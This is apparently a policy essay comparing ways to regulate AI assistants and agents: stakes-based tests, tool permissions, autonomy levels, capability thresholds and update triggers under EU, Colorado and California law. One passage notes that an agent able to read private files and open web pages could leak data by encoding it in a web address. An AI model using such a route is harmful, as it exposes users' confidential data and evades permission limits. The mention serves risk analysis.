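Review is more likely to work when the reviewer has evidence that the software didn't select. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence is useful because a reviewer who sees only the score and the software's explanation of it has little basis for disagreeing. Forming a view before seeing the output probably helps too, since it would address the problem that *Reactive Writers* describes, in which people evaluate what is on the screen instead of coming up with their own answer.

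Giving the reviewer fewer steps to check also helps. Suppose 190 of the agent's 200 steps look up or copy data, and ten pay out money. A reviewer could spend four minutes comparing each payment with the customer's original order. This would take 40 minutes, compared with 67 for spending 20 seconds on every step, and should reveal most errors that led to a wrong payment. It would miss customers the agent wrongly refused to pay, so someone would still have to check a sample of the refusals.

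California's three-part test doesn't require employers to measure how well their recruiters catch the software's mistakes, but an employer could do so by adding 50 deliberately misranked applications to the recruiters' ordinary work and counting how many they correct. If they correct 45, the employer has good evidence of human involvement. If they correct only five, the software is making most of the decisions, even if every recruiter has the training and authority that California requires.

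## What else could a rule turn on, and would it hold better?

An employer can find out how well its recruiters correct a software ranking only after it has bought the software and they have used it. Most companies want to know before then whether a law covers a product, and a precise rule makes this easier than a flexible one.

Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their meaning is settled. Legislators settle what a rule means before people act, while a court or regulator settles what a standard means afterwards. A rule usually takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use, because each person has to work out what it requires and each judge has to apply it to the case at hand. People are also more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is.

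The EU's duty to mark AI-generated text contains both a rule (the 200-token limit in the code of practice) and a standard (the guidelines' exclusion for short texts).

A precise rule costs less overall than a standard only if enough companies apply it before it goes out of date. Suppose a rule costs a regulator €1 million to write and each company €100 to apply, while a standard costs €100,000 to write and each company €1,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall once more than 1,000 companies have applied it. But if products change so fast that the regulator has to rewrite the rule after only 400 companies have applied it, the rule has cost €1.04 million, compared with €500,000 for the standard.

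Making a list longer doesn't make it flexible. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as separate from when its content is decided. Colorado's list of fourteen exempt technologies would therefore still be a rule if the state added a fifteenth. Colorado's test of material influence is closer to a standard, but the attorney general's proposed presumption would turn part of it into a rule.

### How lists go out of date

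According to Friedman's *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2001), new technology can change the facts a law is based on, which may make its categories obsolete or even meaningless. The exemptions for minor assistance were based on the assumption that a tool for finishing sentences does little else.

*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) describes four problems that follow technological change. New conduct may need its own law, it may be unclear how an old law applies, the old law may cover too much or too little, and the reason for it may have disappeared. Exemptions for minor assistance have at least the last three problems. It is unclear whether tapping a smart reply counts as proper review, an exemption for Grammarly now covers its agents, and autocomplete was exempted because the person did most of the writing, which may no longer be true.

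Leaving product names out of a rule helps less than it seems to. Bennett Moses argues that technology-neutral drafting can treat existing technologies properly but can't keep a law working as technology changes. Agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to do that. For example, California's phrase "substantially replace human decisionmaking" names no technology, but its coverage will still change if rankings improve and recruiters stop opening applicants' files.

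Regular review is one remedy. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection II*, discuss a British parliamentary committee's recommendation that the food regulator review its legislation on nanotechnology every three years. They wonder whether that is the best anyone can do, and they see a lasting tension between flexibility and the predictability that companies need. Three years would be too slow for autocomplete, since in about 18 months GitHub went from previewing edits across several files to letting users approve every action in advance.

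Codes of practice are easier to revise than statutes. Brownsword (2019), in *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors*, gives the example of the British code on genetic testing and insurance, which was then in its sixth version. Insurers may not pressure applicants to take a predictive test. They may consider results only for the largest policies, where the most is at stake, and only for conditions that the tests predict well. Neither limit depends on how a laboratory performs the test, so better equipment wouldn't make the code obsolete.

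### Judging the decision, whatever the tool

A stakes-based test similarly applies when a decision matters enough to someone, no matter what software helped to make it. The Colorado General Assembly based its 2026 act partly on this idea, listing seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. The act excludes "low-stakes or routine" matters, such as scheduling and customer service triage, unless they materially influence anyone's access to those things.

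That condition allows for unusual cases. Suppose an agent invites 60 applicants to book an interview but has only 20 slots, which it gives to whoever answers first. The agent is only scheduling, but the schedule determines who gets an interview, so the employer would have trouble calling the task routine.

The listed areas should last longer than any list of tools, because people will still need jobs and housing after today's tools are obsolete. If Colorado kept the areas and dropped its list of exempt tools, the employer who rejects applicants for spelling mistakes could no longer argue that spell-checking is always exempt.

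But a law based on stakes alone would cover almost all the software in a personnel office, even the spell checker used on rejection letters, because almost all of it has something to do with hiring. Legislators therefore add a test of influence, which brings back the difficulty of proving that a ranking changed the recruiter's choice. A law based on stakes also misses harms that don't involve a decision about someone's job or home, such as an agent emailing a confidential contract to the wrong customer.

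Having to judge influence is a drawback, but a stakes-based law confines it to a few areas where mistakes are serious. A legislature can also add areas later. This is harder in the EU, because Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses only within the eight areas that Annex III already lists. The Commission could add a new kind of recruitment software this way, but not email agents in general.

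### What the tool can do, and whether anyone can undo it

A rule could instead depend on an AI system's permissions, such as whether it can read, write, send, spend or delete. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates an agent's autonomy from its *agency*, its capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that does calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but low agency if its only tool is a calculator, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

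*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) divides agency into five levels, each usually including the abilities of those below it. It also treats reversibility as a matter of agency. The design of the oversight determines whether a person must approve an action, while reversibility depends on the action itself and how difficult or expensive it would be to undo in practice.

For email, a rule based on what a tool can do might exempt tools that only read and draft, and require a log and a confirmation step for tools that can send, spend or delete. It would cover both Claude and Gemini once each could send Gmail messages, even if only Gemini waited for approval. Approval would count as a safeguard but would not exempt a tool, so nobody would have to decide whether tapping to approve is a proper review in order to know whether the rule applies.

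Software companies already limit agents in this way. GitHub's background agent can change only one branch and open one pull request per task, and the team can delete the branch. Renaming a field on that branch is much easier to undo than renaming a column in a live database after other companies' software has started using the new name.

A rule limited to irreversible actions could be fairly light. In Anthropic's study of other companies' products, about 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have to confirm about 80 of them rather than all 10,000. That is a lot for one person but manageable for a team.

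Ranking 200 job applicants requires only permission to read their files, so the most influential tool in the hiring example would look harmless under this approach. Permissions can also combine to allow actions that nobody approved. For example, an agent that can read private files and open web pages may be able to send data out by putting it into a web address. Permission to run commands on a computer may include all the other permissions.

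A regulator could treat permission to run any command as permission to send and delete, which would push companies to grant narrower permissions. The ranking also needs a stakes-based rule. Permissions are still unusually easy to check, because an auditor can read them from a configuration file. Checking California's test of human involvement requires finding out what a recruiter does when busy.

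Reversibility is harder to judge than permissions, because it depends on whose position has to be restored. An employer can easily reopen a rejected application a week later, but by then the applicant may have accepted a worse job.

### Five levels in place of one line

Graded levels replace the single line between assistance and autonomy with several smaller steps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines remotely. The best-known version is SAE J3016, an engineering standard for driving automation with levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the driver must keep watching the road while the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted.

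Feng and colleagues also sort agents by what the person has to do. In their example, someone asks an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy, and the agent has the same model and tools throughout.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and completes code |
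| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for such things as passwords and sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

A law could add duties at each higher level. The TrustX framework uses these five levels and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Autocomplete would stay at level 1, and a maker that turned it into a background agent would take on duties gradually.

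To make this enforceable, Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit a working agent and evidence of its behavior to an outside body, which would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may run. The test would start with no human help and add help until the agent passes. For example, if the pass mark is 80% and an agent scores 62% alone, 74% with approvals and 86% when it can consult the user, it would be certified at level 3.

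This test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends partly on its ability. If the developer switched to a stronger model that scored 81% alone, the agent would move to level 5 even if the product's design hadn't changed. This is in tension with Feng and colleagues' main claim that developers can choose autonomy separately from capability.

The levels are also an uncertain guide to risk. Feng and colleagues say that a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so pose similar risks if the user simply approves. They also list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems at level 4. A low level isn't necessarily safe either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, warns that people may rely too much on agents even at level 1 of a different scale by Morris and colleagues. The experiments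 with opinionated autocomplete suggest much the same.

The two scales also use the same words differently. The consultant is the AI at level 2 of the Morris scale, but the person at level 3 of Feng's. A law that referred to "consultant-level systems" could therefore mean software that waits for questions or software that runs the project.

The comparison with cars has a limit too. A car's driving system does one job, and an engineer can test whether it needs a driver who watches the road. An assistant in a code editor can move from level 1 to level 4 when the user picks another menu option. A regulator could solve this by certifying each assistant at its highest available level, but a programmer who approves every change would then be using a level 4 product.

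That may be acceptable, because the company could sell a version with the menu locked. Levels would also make the law's assumptions easier to see, because a legislator who wanted to exempt level 2 would have to say what the user does at that level. But a level doesn't show what the tool can damage, which is why *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* uses a separate scale for agency alongside the autonomy scale it adapted from Feng and colleagues.

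### How capable the model is

The AI Act already contains a test based on capability. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The law uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and gives its developer extra duties.

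The European Commission also uses computing power for modified models. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Act doesn't specify when a modified model counts as new, so the Commission's guidelines set a threshold of one third of the original computing power. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a company adapting the model would reach the threshold at 10²⁴. Training it further on the company's own emails might take 10²⁰, one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

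Developers can give a model a tool that sends email, or remove the approval step, without any training. A product could therefore go from suggesting text in grey to sending email on its own without coming any closer to a threshold based on training. A capability test would also treat a one-click reply and an agent in Gmail the same if Gemini 3 powered both, and it could miss a small model that deletes files unsupervised.

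Feng and colleagues describe safety policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that treated a model's ability to complete certain long tasks alone, such as AI research or earning its own revenue, as a sign of higher risk. Such tests measure what matters more directly than a count of calculations does, but they are harder to run, partly because long test tasks are scarce, as METR found.

Capability tests are still useful for regulating model developers. A model that can help someone break into computer systems is dangerous whether that person uses a chat box or an agent. Only a few companies can train such models, so it makes sense to place capability-based duties on them. Products that other companies build would need a separate rule.

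### Looking again when the product changes

All four tests can give the right answer when a product goes on sale and the wrong one a year later. A fifth approach requires another assessment when the product changes.

Under the AI Act, the trigger is a *substantial modification*, meaning a change to a system already on the market that wasn't foreseen or planned in the first conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The provider then has to assess the system again as if it were new.

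*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer's recruitment software, which has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the change is probably substantial. Several smaller changes are less clear cases. The retailer might apply the software to all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist through the ordinary settings menu. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. The paper is part of a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

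Because later changes are compared with the first assessment, providers have a reason to write it broadly. A provider that foresees ten kinds of change in that assessment can make all ten without a new one, as long as they stay within the limits described there.

Changing one product can also affect another that nobody has touched. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risks before surgery, and a second system uses those scores to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first system's provider recalibrates it, with good results for elderly patients. The alarms may then work less well, although their software hasn't changed. Something similar could happen to an email agent that uses another company's scores to decide which customers to answer first.

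Schnurr points out that the framework doesn't fit general-purpose assistants well, because most of them have no conformity assessment to compare anything with. If a provider adds tools and planning to an assistant, and an employer connects it to the company's files, the agent might end up doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. The Act's rule on changed purposes is based on the assumption that somebody chose the new purpose.

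### Would a new default count?

The most relevant ways of updating the law here are the AI Act's "substantial modification", the Commission's power to amend Article 6(3), and Colorado's "material update". Suppose the makers of two products each change a default setting. A recruitment platform that both laws cover used to show every applicant in ranked order and now hides the bottom half. A code editor used to ask for confirmation of each action and now has a second model approve each one, as Claude Code did from August 2026.

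| Mechanism | Recruitment platform hides the bottom half | Code editor approves its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: substantial modification | Probably triggered, unless the first assessment foresaw it | Not triggered, because there was no assessment |
| AI Act: power to amend Article 6(3) | Not triggered by any product change | Not triggered |
| Colorado: material update | Triggered, and the employer must receive notice | Not triggered, because the act didn't cover the editor |

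The European Commission can change parts of the law instead of the product. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, it says it may add or modify conditions in the Article 6(3) filter without waiting for a full new law. It must also review the list of high-risk uses every year. According to *Recital 173* of the EU AI Act, such powers exist so that the framework can adapt "where necessary".

Under Chapter XI of the EU AI Act, the Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The high-risk rules for listed uses apply only from December 2027, so the Commission will have about 20 months of experience with the filter before the first period ends. The power then continues automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. If many office programs began recommending outcomes by default, the Commission could respond, but only after gathering evidence and completing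 a formal procedure, and the software might change again in the meantime.

Of the three definitions, only Colorado's mentions default settings. It covers any update, including new defaults and new documentation, that the developer should know is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs, performance or stated use. The developer must then notify each customer within a reasonable time. It can publish the details in release notes if it also sends customers a direct notice, and it must keep change logs for at least three years.

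This duty is modest, but it addresses a real problem, since the benefits office in the earlier example might not have noticed that an update had changed its legal position. But only a tool the act already covers can have a material update, so the update that first makes a writing assistant rank applicants by default doesn't count. That update might instead fall under another definition, *intentional and substantial modification*, which covers deliberate changes to a tool's intended, advertised or configured use. A company that turns an ordinary tool into a covered one in this way becomes its developer.

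Feng and colleagues' certificates would give ordinary assistants the starting assessment they lack. A certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or working environment changed, though a minor update could go through a quicker renewal. Claude Code's new default might not make a certificate lapse, because users could already choose auto mode before August and the highest available level stayed the same. The new default did change how the software behaved for people who never opened the settings. A trigger has to name defaults, as Colorado's does, to be sure of covering such a change.

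Software companies would object that they can't stop for an assessment for every update. If a product changes every week and an assessment takes three weeks, the company could assess only about a third of its updates. EU product law offers a partial answer. Schnurr notes that under existing guidance, a company needn't repeat tests on parts that a change doesn't affect. He also suggests lists of changes that do and don't count, like those in EU guidance on medical devices. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, uses factors such as whether an update opens a new way to attack the product. Giving an inbox assistant permission to send mail would probably count, but changing its font wouldn't.

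Small updates can also add up, as short suggestions do. Suppose each of eight updates makes a recruitment tool one percentage point less accurate for older applicants. No single update looks material, but comparing the tool with the version that passed the assessment would show a drop of eight points. The AI Act's fixed starting point is therefore better here than a test applied to each update separately.

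The details on substantial modification are still missing. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on it, and Schnurr's paper partly lists what they should contain.

### All five tests on five kinds of tool

To compare the approaches, suppose each becomes a simple law. The first covers tools that affect a hiring decision. The second covers tools that can send, spend or delete. The third covers agents at level 3 or above, the fourth covers products that run on a leading model, and the fifth covers products that have gained a new tool or default since their last assessment.

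| Tool | Stakes | Permissions | Levels | Capability | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | Missed, unless mistakes count against applicants | Missed | Missed | Missed if it uses a word list | Missed |
| Phrase completion | Missed, unless it supplies the verdict | Missed | Missed | Caught if it shares an agent's model | Caught when it starts editing other files |
| Smart reply | Caught if the reply turns someone down | Unclear, if one tap both picks and sends | Missed | Caught if a leading model writes it | Caught when it starts sending by itself |
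| Inline agent | Caught if it ranks applicants | Caught if it can delete files | Depends on the menu | Caught on a leading model | Caught when the default approval changes |
| Background agent | Caught if it screens applicants, missed if it orders stationery | Caught, unless it can only propose changes | Caught | Missed on a small model | Missed if it was always an agent and hasn't changed |

The capability column hardly separates the tools, because whether a tool is covered depends on which model its maker used. The rule in the update column applies only when a company changes an existing product, so it needs another test for first releases, such as a new background agent.

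A test based on permissions would miss an agent that can only read files but ranks job applicants, while a test based on stakes would miss an agent that orders stationery with a company card. A law that applied when an agent met either test would cover both. It would also cover an agent that only sends meeting reminders, so the duties attached to permission to send messages would have to be small, perhaps keeping a log and providing a way to stop the agent.

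The two tests also differ in what they cost to apply. A company can check permissions before it buys a product, which gives that test much of the predictability of a rule. The test of influence on a decision remains a standard, and someone may have to study how an office works before applying it. Legislators could save money by requiring that study only in the few areas where the stakes are high.

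None of these alternatives covers the opinionated autocomplete from the experiments, except incidentally, because of the model it runs on or when it last changed. The autocomplete makes no decisions about anyone, sends nothing and waits for a keypress each time. To cover it, a rule would have to address what the suggestions contain or whose views the provider has told the model to favour.
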